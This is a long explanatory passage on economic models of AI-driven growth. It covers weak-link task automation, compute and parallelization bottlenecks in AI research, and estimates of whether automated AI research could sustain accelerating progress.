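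Jones and Tonetti also asked what would have happened if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. At least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared. Most growth came from using machines for more tasks, because improving machines at the tasks they already do has a limited effect on output while the remaining tasks are weak links.

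However, these results depend on ChatGPT's estimates. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the lower bound on the gap in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. In an earlier draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. Machines have almost certainly improved faster than people, but the size of the gap is much less clear.

The elasticity of substitution between tasks has better support. Studies of how easily machines replace labour in general mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower, because those studies also count the replacement that happens when a task moves from people to machines. Jones and Tonetti also found that the share of income going to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, even as computing power kept growing enormously.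 If computing were a good substitute for other inputs, its share should have kept rising. But all this evidence comes from machines that could do only particular tasks, so it may not apply to AI that can learn most of them.

### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti added the idea equation to simulate the future. Part of output pays for research, research makes machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and output rises further. Automation speeds up both ordinary production and research.

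The baseline continues the historical pattern of private business. Growth in income per person starts at 2% a year and reaches only 2.5% by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been without the acceleration. In May 2026, Jones presented results with slightly faster growth, which rises from 2.0% to 2.3%, 2.6% and eventually 3.0%.

Jones and Tonetti modelled three scenarios. In one, machines eventually take over every task and growth explodes. In another, people keep about 3% of tasks forever, and growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. In the baseline, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. The three paths are practically identical for the first 75 years. So growth over the next few decades is slow because people still do many tasks and machines take them over slowly, whether or not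 some tasks can never be automated.

A faster simulation assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Jones calls this case "Moore's Law everywhere", after the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In the March draft, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. The May figures are higher, at 4.7%, 7.3% and 13%. In the March draft, income becomes infinite before 2060 if machines eventually take over every task.

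This simulation starts in 2020, when actual growth did not jump to 4% or 5%, so how long the transition takes is more informative than its dates. In the simulation, automating the weak links takes about 40 years, even when machines improve as fast as computers have.

Several of the main results changed between Jones and Tonetti's draft of January 2026 and the one of March:

| | January | March |
|---|---|---|
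| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Machines' lead over people, in points a year | at least 5 | at least 3 |
| Productivity growth lost without new automation since 1950 | 134% | 87% |
| Gain from unlimited cognitive work, without job changes | 50% | under 20% |
| Income in 2060 compared with steady growth | 19% higher | 13% higher |
| Baseline growth in the very long run | accelerates without limit | settles at 19% a year |
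| "Moore's Law everywhere" case | not included | included |

The 134% means productivity would have fallen. When the two economists presented the January results, Balsinde summed them up in *Past Automation and Future AI* as explosive growth with a 75-year delay. With the faster case added, the delay could be much shorter.

The change in long-run growth comes mainly from the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti combine all the feedback in the baseline into one number, which has to be above 1 for growth to accelerate without limit while population is constant. It is approximately

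(0.5% + x/(1−σ)) / 3%

where 0.5% is how fast people improve, x is the share of remaining human tasks that firms automate each year, and 3% is the initial growth of total output. If x is 1.7% and σ is 0.3, the result is just under 1. If σ is 0.5, it is 1.3. A modest change in a parameter that economists can estimate only roughly is therefore enough to decide whether growth explodes.

Jones expects growth to accelerate gradually and believes AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. Jones warns that weak links delay the benefits of AI without delaying the harms. Producing something requires every link in the chain to work, but breaking one link can be enough to do great damage. An AI that is superhuman only at software could help someone hack the financial system long before it transforms the economy.

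### A race between automation and scarcity

Davidson and colleagues find much faster growth with a different model. It has several research sectors, and progress in one can speed up research in another. Better software, for example, speeds up research on chips. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. Growth accelerates without limit if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation that follows recent trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years.

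They also find that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if automation advances fast enough. As machines get better at the tasks they already do, the remaining human tasks become relatively scarcer and limit growth more. Each newly automated task removes one of these constraints and frees people to work on the others. Growth stays modest if machines take over tasks slowly, but if they do so quickly enough, no task stays scarce for long.

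Jones and Tonetti's equations allow a rough estimate of how fast is fast enough. If the share of income that goes to machines is stable, and we leave aside other influences on productivity, income per person grows by

0.5% + x/(1−σ)

a year. For growth of 30%, x would have to be about 15% if the elasticity is 0.5, 21% if it is 0.3, and 24% if it is 0.2. Past automation has been far slower:

| | Remaining human tasks automated each year | Time for the human share to halve |
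|---|---|---|
| Private business since 1950 | 1.7% | 41 years |
| Computer industry, 1987–2017 | 4.2% | 17 years |
| Needed for 30% growth | 15–24% | 3–5 years |

The required speed of automation is less sensitive to the elasticity than the gain from automation is. In the earlier table, lowering the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.2 cut the gain from automating 99% of the economy from a hundredfold to about threefold. Here, the same change raises the required rate of automation by little more than half. Better estimates of the elasticity would therefore help, but the dispute about explosive growth is mostly about how fast tasks will be automated.

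The two models are closer than their main results suggest. Jones and Tonetti also find that growth explodes once machines can do everything, and Davidson and colleagues accept that slow automation would hold growth back. But the six-year simulation starts with software research already fully automated, so it can't be used to estimate how long that automation will take. AI laboratories may have weak links too, such as the computing power they need for experiments.

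### Aiming research at the bottleneck

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, a new idea makes machines better at every task, by amounts fixed in advance. Coey objects that companies would have strong incentives to direct research at the bottleneck tasks, and basic economics supports this. In a competitive market, a 1% improvement in a group of tasks raises output by 1% multiplied by the group's share of income. If human tasks earn 60% of income, a 1% improvement in them raises output by 0.6%. As spending shifts towards those tasks, the reward for improving or automating them grows.

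*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models a related mechanism, in which machines get better at a task as they gather data on it. When tasks substitute poorly for each other, the tasks with the least data become weak links, but investors also put more capital into them, and automation keeps increasing.

However, Jones and Tonetti's numbers may already implicitly include this mechanism. Inventors had the same incentive after 1950, when rising wages made every remaining human task more expensive. They responded to it, and firms still automated only about 1.7% of those tasks a year. Coey's mechanism would change the forecast only if it made automation faster than it was in the past. This could happen if AI provides researchers who can switch to whichever task is scarcest, whereas a human expert takes years to retrain in a new field. But a large reward does not make a task easy to automate, and Coey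 acknowledges that suggesting such an extension is much easier than modeling it.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) questions whether all the remaining tasks are bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed set of tasks, each necessary for output. Their examples of tasks that may stay with people for decades include comforting a dementia patient through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sports. Bayesian Investor replies that some of these are not needed to expand production, since robots could build factories and power stations without anybody playing professional football.

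That is a good reason to doubt that one hard-to-automate task could stop industrial growth. It is less convincing for GDP as a whole, because GDP also counts care, teaching and entertainment. If people spend most of their income on services that only humans can provide, Baumol's argument still applies to GDP, even while factories multiply.

### What would settle the dispute

Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, and attributes nearly all of the difference to when robots will match people at general physical work. Bayesian Investor expects this around 2030, while Jones's slower calibration implies the 2040s or later. Once people are no longer needed, the elasticity between human and machine tasks no longer matters, but energy or something else may become the new weak link.

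Bayesian Investor bases this forecast partly on tests by the evaluator METR, in which AI completes longer and longer tasks. Jones and Tonetti's industry data end between 2017 and 2023, so they could hardly show such a change. But METR's tests mainly cover computer work, so the claim that the trend extends to physical tasks is an extrapolation.

A test also shows what AI can do on its own, whereas automation in Jones and Tonetti's sense requires machines to do a task more cheaply than people. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said we should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more. Jones explains that they do much more than read scans, so automating part of the job can make the rest more valuable. A self-driving car, by contrast, can take over all of a taxi driver's job, but such cars are still spreading more than 20 years after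 a 2005 race for them.

The most useful evidence would come from repeatedly measuring how many tasks on a fixed list still need people, using a more reliable method than asking a chatbot about past decades. If the number halves in 40 years, Jones and Tonetti's baseline is about right. If it halves in three to five years, growth could become explosive even with a low elasticity. The measurement would have to cover physical work as well as office work, because an AI that did every cognitive task would still leave people with half of today's labour income.

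The share of income that goes to computers would be a second sign. It should rise if AI takes over new tasks faster than it lowers the cost of tasks already automated, as computers seem to have done in the late 1990s, and fall if AI mostly lowers those costs. GDP would be a poor early guide, because growth would respond strongly only after machines had taken over most of the remaining tasks.

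## Experiments, computing power and parallel work in AI research

Davidson's example of 100 million AI researchers counts only the chips that run them. An AI laboratory also needs chips to test new ideas and train the next model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves out both uses and acknowledges this as an important restriction. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that a model in which thinking alone drives progress will overstate the case for a software intelligence explosion if progress also needs experiments that stay expensive.

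### How far a fixed stock of chips can go

A million AI researchers would have many more ideas than a thousand human researchers, but they could not run many more experiments on the same chips. They could plan each experiment better up to a point, after which extra researchers would mostly wait for results.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, add this problem to the idea equation. They replace research effort, R, with a combination of researchers and computing power, using the same kind of formula as the earlier laboratory example. What happens on a fixed stock of chips, once AI can replace human researchers, depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two:

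- **Above 1:** Researchers can make up for missing experiments, and progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, as before.
- **Exactly 1:** Progress accelerates only if λ, multiplied by the weight of researchers in the formula, is larger than β.
- **Below 1:** Research effort has a ceiling, however many AI researchers there are. Progress can keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find.

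Whitfill and Wu find a negative β fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have produced an explosion.

AI software could improve much faster even if research effort has a ceiling. The table shows how many times faster it would improve if the number of researchers increased but computing power did not, with the two given equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | 100 times the researchers | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
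|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 7.7 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 10 | 316 | no limit |

After the jump, progress would slow again in percentage terms, because research effort could no longer rise to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In other industries, economists' estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and machines range from about 0.45 to 0.87. One estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7. If that value applied to AI research, it would limit AI progress to about six times its present speed.

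### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research itself. If wages double relative to the price of computing, a company that can easily replace researchers with chips will buy far more computing per employee, while one that needs both in fixed proportions will barely change its mix. Their data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 gave them 27 annual observations.

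The baseline estimate is 2.58, which means that when wages double relative to the price of computing, companies use six times as much computing per employee. At that value, chips would not be a serious bottleneck.

Whitfill and Wu's second version counts experiments instead of computing power. As AI models grow, a test at nearly full size needs more computing power, so they divide the computing power available for research by the amount used for training. The estimated elasticity then falls to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, adding researchers achieves nothing unless the number of large experiments also increases.

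The two versions give different results because one uses the price of computing and the other uses the price of a full-size experiment. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as buyers do when they can switch to a cheaper substitute. But training runs grew so quickly that the price of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages. By this measure, companies spent a growing share on something that was becoming more expensive, which suggests they had no good substitute for it.

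The gap persists when Whitfill and Wu change the sample or the method:

| | Computing power | Full-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Another measure of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

In the last row, even the first version falls below 1, although the margin of error includes values above it.

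The weakest data concern the computing used for research. Whitfill and Wu assume that it was a third of the computing used for training in every company and every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of research and development computing and final training runs took 10%. The elasticities would not change if the true ratio was different but constant, but if it shifted over time, the second estimate could be badly off, because the assumption holds the number of full-size experiments constant. The assumption also puts training computing on both sides of the second equation, which partly explains why that version fits the data so closely.

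Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the versions. The first has better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to it should not have changed the result. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and propose that laboratories randomly assign extra staff to some teams and extra computing power to others.

### Davidson's reply to the chip objection

Davidson had already answered the objection as it applies to a research group, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One of his replies is that estimates from other industries are a poor guide, because they typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to machines varied about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms eventually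 reorganise to use whatever is plentiful. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise a laboratory in weeks.

The estimates also describe the effect of adding workers and leave out the effect of having better ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, supports the idea that better judgment produces more progress from the same amount of experimental computing. However, its tasks are much easier than research on the largest models because they run on a single chip and can be scored quickly and reliably.

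Davidson also argues that more efficient algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close to full size matter, and that the computing power these need does not fall relative to the largest training runs. Davidson answers that the world's capacity for such experiments shrank considerably over ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithms kept improving.

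This is good evidence that small experiments can replace large ones, but weaker evidence that researchers can replace chips, because the total computing power available for small experiments grew quickly throughout those years.

Davidson concludes that the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1, mainly because lower values imply a maximum speed of progress that seems too low. This rests on a judgment, informed by conversations with people in the field, about what unlimited AI researchers could achieve. In this range, a shortage of chips makes little difference at first but a great deal later. With 100 times as many researchers, progress is 6 to 10 times faster. With 100,000 times as many, it is 20 to 316 times faster. Davidson estimated a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute would grow 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

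If the elasticity is below 1, a fixed stock of chips eventually stops the acceleration, but possibly only after AI progress has become many times faster. Automating more research tasks can overcome bottlenecks in Davidson and colleagues' model, but it would not remove a shortage of chips. Building more chips could, and how quickly that can happen depends on investment, factories and energy.

### Algorithms that work best at large scale

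Davidson's reply relies on small experiments, but some improvements barely show up in them. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigated which algorithms were responsible.

The researchers took a small language model, removed modern techniques one at a time, and measured how much more computing it needed to perform equally well. Most of the techniques had each cut the computing needed by less than half. Together, the techniques made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network common before 2017. Published estimates for techniques the researchers did not test raised the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

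The team then trained models of different sizes. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets gives even an early transformer a 352-fold advantage. At that scale, dividing computing better between larger models and more data contributed another factor of 3.7, and all the other techniques contributed a factor of 2.6. These gains multiply to about 3,400, and the first two changes account for 88% of the doublings in efficiency.

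The extrapolation is long, since the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The study also stops at 2023 and did not test improvements in training data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* tested for gains that grow with scale and found them negligible, but it relied on a statistical fit to published models, which separates the effects of scale and time less well than direct experiments do. The computation used to train notable models rose about fourfold a year, so such a fit can easily attribute gains from scale to the passage of time.

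Compute-centric models usually multiply the quality of algorithms, A, by the computing used in training, T, to get AI capability, C. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this equation with an extreme alternative:

C = A · T

C = min(A, T) · T

In the second equation, better algorithms help only until A equals T. Suppose that T stays at 100:

| A | C = A · T | C = min(A, T) · T |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
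| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

Capability in the last column stalls at T² because the newer algorithms need larger training runs than the laboratory can carry out. The AI researchers then stop improving too, which breaks the feedback loop. If T rose to 1,000, the limit would rise to 1,000,000.

The same problem affects measurements of past progress, which modelers use to forecast future progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same technique, which makes them twice as efficient as a plain transformer. The algorithms seem to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with a plain transformer.

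Cunningham and colleagues accept that the simple equation is wrong but offer another explanation for the evidence. Laboratories may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected larger runs every year. They had little reason to look for algorithms that needed more computing power than they could get, and could not have tested them. If computing power stopped growing, laboratories might look for algorithms that get more out of small runs.

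A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun gives some support to this. Entrants try to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible on eight chips (METR, 2026). According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. They cite Gundlach and colleagues as finding equally fast progress for the largest models, but only 1.5-fold a year for small ones. Progress on a small, fixed target can evidently be quick, although some of the improvements may have come from research on larger models.

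If the second equation were exactly true, holding training computing power fixed would stop AI capability from accelerating. If laboratories can redirect their research towards small runs, the acceleration would be slower but could continue. To test this, a laboratory would have to hold its training budget fixed for years, and no leading company has had a reason to do so.

### Research that has to happen in order

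Even unlimited chips would not let a laboratory do all its research at once. The idea equation partly allows for this through λ. If λ is 0.5, a million times as many researchers make progress only a thousand times faster. But the equation sets no upper limit on the speed of progress, so a trillion times as many researchers would make it a million times faster.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds it implausible that adding researchers could speed up progress without limit. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to think of improvements, install them, test them and try again. AI research has the same problem. Each step of a training run uses the result of the step before, so extra chips allow more runs at the same time, but only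 faster chips or better methods shorten each run. Researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find.

Trammell therefore adds another quantity, parallelization technology (P), which determines how much research effort a laboratory can usefully absorb at once. Examples include a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to a factory simultaneously and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. The effective research effort is the smaller of R and P.

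In the fastest of the earlier growth paths, dA/dt = R and research effort equals A squared. Adding a limit on parallel work gives Trammell's three cases:

| How P grows | Equation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| As fast as research effort, P = A² | dA/dt = A² | Infinite after one year |
| More slowly than effort but faster than technology, P = A^1.5 | dA/dt = A^1.5 | Infinite after two years |
| Only as fast as technology, P = A | dA/dt = A | Steady exponential growth |

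The limit therefore leaves the acceleration unchanged, slows it, or stops it, depending on how quickly P improves. If the acceleration stops, automating research could still raise the growth rate, but the rate would not keep rising.

Trammell thinks a lack of researchers was usually the tighter limit in the past. If so, historical data cannot distinguish these cases. If algorithms have improved more slowly than research effort has grown, neither kind of model predicts an explosion on a fixed stock of chips. If they have improved faster, the standard model predicts an explosion, while Trammell's also requires an estimate of P. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which appeared three months after Trammell's article, still uses only a constant λ.

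*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) models how many competing projects the American Air Force should fund. It starts from the finding that parallel projects may be most efficient in the early stages of development, when work is cheap. If AI research is similar, a laboratory could test many small ideas at once but would still have to try the few most expensive ones mostly one at a time.

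AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. Copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and share code and experiment logs, so Trammell expects automation to bring a large one-time rise in P. But copies of one model tend to think alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones. Each AI researcher could also become more intelligent, which would speed up research without adding researchers.

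Trammell proposes measuring the limit on parallel work by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for the same length of time. Fixing the time separates the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Researchers could then see at what group size the agents start to duplicate each other's work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

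Existing tests on NanoGPT are similar to this experiment but don't answer its question. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents spent two weeks and about 10,000 training runs on a version of the contest that counts training steps. They cut the human record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, a 2% reduction. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* compares 18 models across 153 autonomous runs, but it doesn't compare teams of different sizes.

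METR (2026) compared what agents and people achieve with the same money. People need roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement on NanoGPT. The agents did better than people on small budgets, but their progress soon levelled off, and people became the better investment somewhere between $0 and $3,000. If an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, a second run adds less than the first because fewer of them are left to find. This limits what agents can discover, whereas Trammell's limit concerns how many can work at once. The weakest models in METR's test made no real progress while the strongest clearly did, so the result could change as models improve.

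### Faster progress where answers are easy to check

NanoGPT suits AI agents partly because a training run takes less than two minutes, so they can quickly find out whether an idea worked. METR expects some research on the most advanced models, such as making a finished model run faster, to take similarly little time and computing to check. But researchers may need to spend millions of dollars on computing to learn how much a new method for the main phase of training helps.

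Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Since only narrow capabilities feed back into research, they could accelerate while broad ones lag behind.

Suppose that the elasticities of the research loop add up to 1.2, so that algorithms improve faster and faster, but that each 1% improvement in algorithms lowers the responsiveness of broad capabilities to further improvements by 0.3%. A lack of training data for practical work could cause this decline. Cunningham and colleagues' test for broad capabilities adds 1.2 and −0.3 to get 0.9, which is below 1, so the growth of broad capabilities slows down even as research accelerates. The acceleration stays confined to some abilities unless narrow research leads to something of general use, such as an algorithm that learns new jobs from very few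 examples.

Uneven progress can also stop the research loop itself. Suppose that training an AI involves two necessary processes and that AI can improve only the second. If their computing costs add up, overall efficiency follows the formula

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. Let each process cost 50 units of computing at first, for a total of 100. Halving the cost of the second reduces the total to 75, which raises overall efficiency by 33%. The next halving raises it by 20%, and the one after that by 11%. Even if the second process became free, the total could not fall below 50. This is the weak-link formula with an elasticity of 0.5, now applied inside an AI laboratory.

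Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. Progress may meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration for a while and then stall until AI also learns to improve the first process. A spurt can also end because an algorithm approaches a natural limit. For example, software that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

How long a spurt lasts depends on how much of the remaining progress can be checked with little computing power. Gundlach and colleagues' results are discouraging, because the switch to transformers alone accounts for 72% of the doublings they reconstruct, and its full value appeared only at large scale. But small experiments have produced important discoveries too. Muon, a method for adjusting a network during training, was first developed for NanoGPT, and developers have since adopted it widely. If AI agents can find more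 methods like it, small experiments could also speed up research that takes a lot of computing power to check.

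## Estimating whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration

Every better algorithm gives a laboratory more AI research labour, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas. Eth and Davidson (2025), in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate the contest between these two effects with an AI that writes one research paper a month. Each time the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies. What happens next depends on how many papers the next doubling takes:

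| Doubling of efficiency | Copies at work | Papers needed, if the number triples | Months taken | Papers needed, if it rises by half | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

If the number of papers needed to double efficiency triples with each doubling, ideas get harder to find faster than the copies multiply, and progress slows. If it rises by half, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. If it doubles, progress is exponential. This is the borderline case, and it corresponds to a return to research of 1.

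Whether the return is above or below 1 matters less in the first year than later. Suppose AI takes over all software research and software's first doubling takes a month. With a return of 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still becomes about 30 times better within a year. With a return of 3, those four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

### Inferring the return from past growth

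Nobody has yet seen AI do all the research, so economists estimate the return from years in which people did it. In the idea equation, technology grows at the rate R^λ / A^β. This rate is constant only if the top and the bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which gives

λ/β = growth rate of technology / growth rate of research effort

If algorithmic efficiency doubled twice a year while research effort doubled once, the return would be 2. This method does not need separate estimates of λ and β, but it requires technology to have grown at a steady rate.

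Suppose that λ and β are both 1, so the true return is 1, and that research effort and technology have long grown by 10% a year. Effort then starts to grow by 50% a year. Technology at first still grows by 10%, so the formula gives a return of only 0.2. Four years later, technology is growing by about 32% a year, and the formula gives 0.65. Estimates therefore tend to be too low during a research boom and too high while progress is slowing. AI laboratories have been in such a boom since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and the acceleration in pretraining during 2026 makes it even less safe to assume steady growth.

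*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known estimates for other technologies. The paper treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by what each one achieves. In many industries, it found that research effort rose substantially while each researcher achieved much less. With λ set to 1, its value of β is 3.1 for the whole American economy, which means a return of about 0.32, and 0.2 for computer chips, which means a return of about 5.

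Software lies between these extremes. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) covers several kinds of software, and Eth and Davidson list its central estimates:

| Field | Return to research |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

Image recognition is the closest of these to modern AI, and its estimates range from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson adjust the estimates upward because the estimates leave out two kinds of progress. Improvements made after the main phase of training, such as fine-tuning, might double the return, and new abilities that measures of efficiency miss might double it again. Their best guess for AI software is therefore between 1 and 4. But both adjustments are rough judgments, and without them the data do not show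 whether the return is above 1.

### What counts as research effort

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, show that the estimated return to research effort depends heavily on how that effort is measured. When they used the number of published papers on language processing, they estimated a return of about 1.9 for language models. But this count leaves out relevant research in other fields. For example, language models use "residual connections", which draw heavily on image recognition research.

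They also tried measuring effort inside one company. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing about 3.7-fold. Ho and Whitfill gave computing two-thirds of the weight, because it takes roughly that share of research spending. Algorithms improved about threefold a year. In continuous growth rates, the calculation is

1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

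The return has halved, mainly because OpenAI grew faster than the research literature. The lower figure may be too low, since laboratories also use ideas from universities, where staff and computing have probably grown more slowly.

Adjusting for a fixed stock of chips has a larger effect. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing is 1, only the third of the return attributed to labour counts towards the threshold of 1. This puts all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below the threshold, including the one based on papers. Eth and Davidson's range would fall to between 0.3 and 1.3. Whether a software intelligence explosion looks likely therefore depends more on how easily researchers can do without extra chips than on the statistics.

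### Automating chip research as well

AI can also design better chips and raise the output that pays for them. Davidson and colleagues combine these loops, using a β of 3.1 for technology in general, 0.2 for chips and about 1 for software. They call growth "explosive" if its rate keeps rising.

A simplified version of their condition reproduces the main thresholds. Suppose AI does a share f of research tasks and 1% more AI labour raises research effort by f%. In the long run, 1% more effort improves a technology by 1/β%, where β is 1 for software and 0.2 for chips. So 1% more AI labour improves software by f% and chips by 5f%. Both improvements add to the supply of AI labour, and growth accelerates if together they add more than 1%.

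| What AI helps to automate | Condition | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Software research only | f > 1 | impossible; 100% only reaches the boundary |
| Chip research only | 5f > 1 | 20% |
| Software and chip research | 6f > 1 | 17% |
| All research and ordinary production | 6f + economic loop > 1 | about 13% |

In the last row, chips contribute about 0.67 and software 0.13. The remaining 0.2 comes from the economic loop, in which extra output buys more chips. This calculation gives ordinary machines their usual weight of about a third in production.

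Software alone is near the threshold for acceleration because its β is about 1. If the true value is 0.9, automating slightly more than 90% of software research is enough, but if it is 1.1, even full automation is too little. Automating even a little research elsewhere raises the total clearly above the threshold of 1. With software research fully automated and chip research 5% automated, the total is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, which explains why growth explodes in Davidson and colleagues' six-year simulation.

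The low thresholds depend heavily on the historical return to chip research, which Eth and Davidson warn may be too high because it includes gains that came from larger factories and more experienced workers. If the true return is 2.5 instead of 5, the threshold rises from 20% to 40% for chip research alone, and from 17% to 29% for chips and software together. They also note that much of the growth in chip research spending paid for more expensive experiments, which AI labour may not replace. The thresholds determine only whether growth eventually accelerates, and in an economy slightly above them, the acceleration could take decades to become visible.

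### How much one better model adds

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Among past models, the score rises by about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute, so one point corresponds to roughly 15% more compute or 15% better algorithms.

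By one estimate, algorithms have become three times as good each year while research effort has also tripled, so the return to research is 1. At that return, algorithms that are 15% better need 15% more research effort to keep improving at the same percentage rate. Progress therefore speeds up if a model that scores one point higher raises research effort by more than 15%, and slows if it raises effort by less, unless more people or chips make up the difference.

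For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. At the time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold, which would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

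Multiplying the elasticities gives the loop a total strength of about 0.56, which works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. A 1% improvement from outside the loop leads to a further 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on, until the total is about 2.3%. AI could therefore more than double the long-run effect of hiring people and buying chips, but it could not replace continued growth in those inputs.

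The result is sensitive to how quickly algorithms have improved. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates, and each one gives a different threshold if research effort still triples every year:

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Return to research | Research gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (main training, small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (main training, largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
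| 3-fold (main training, used in the calculation) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of training) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages, a higher estimate) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

The average since February 2025 may also obscure a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the gain would be about 19% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is probably growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

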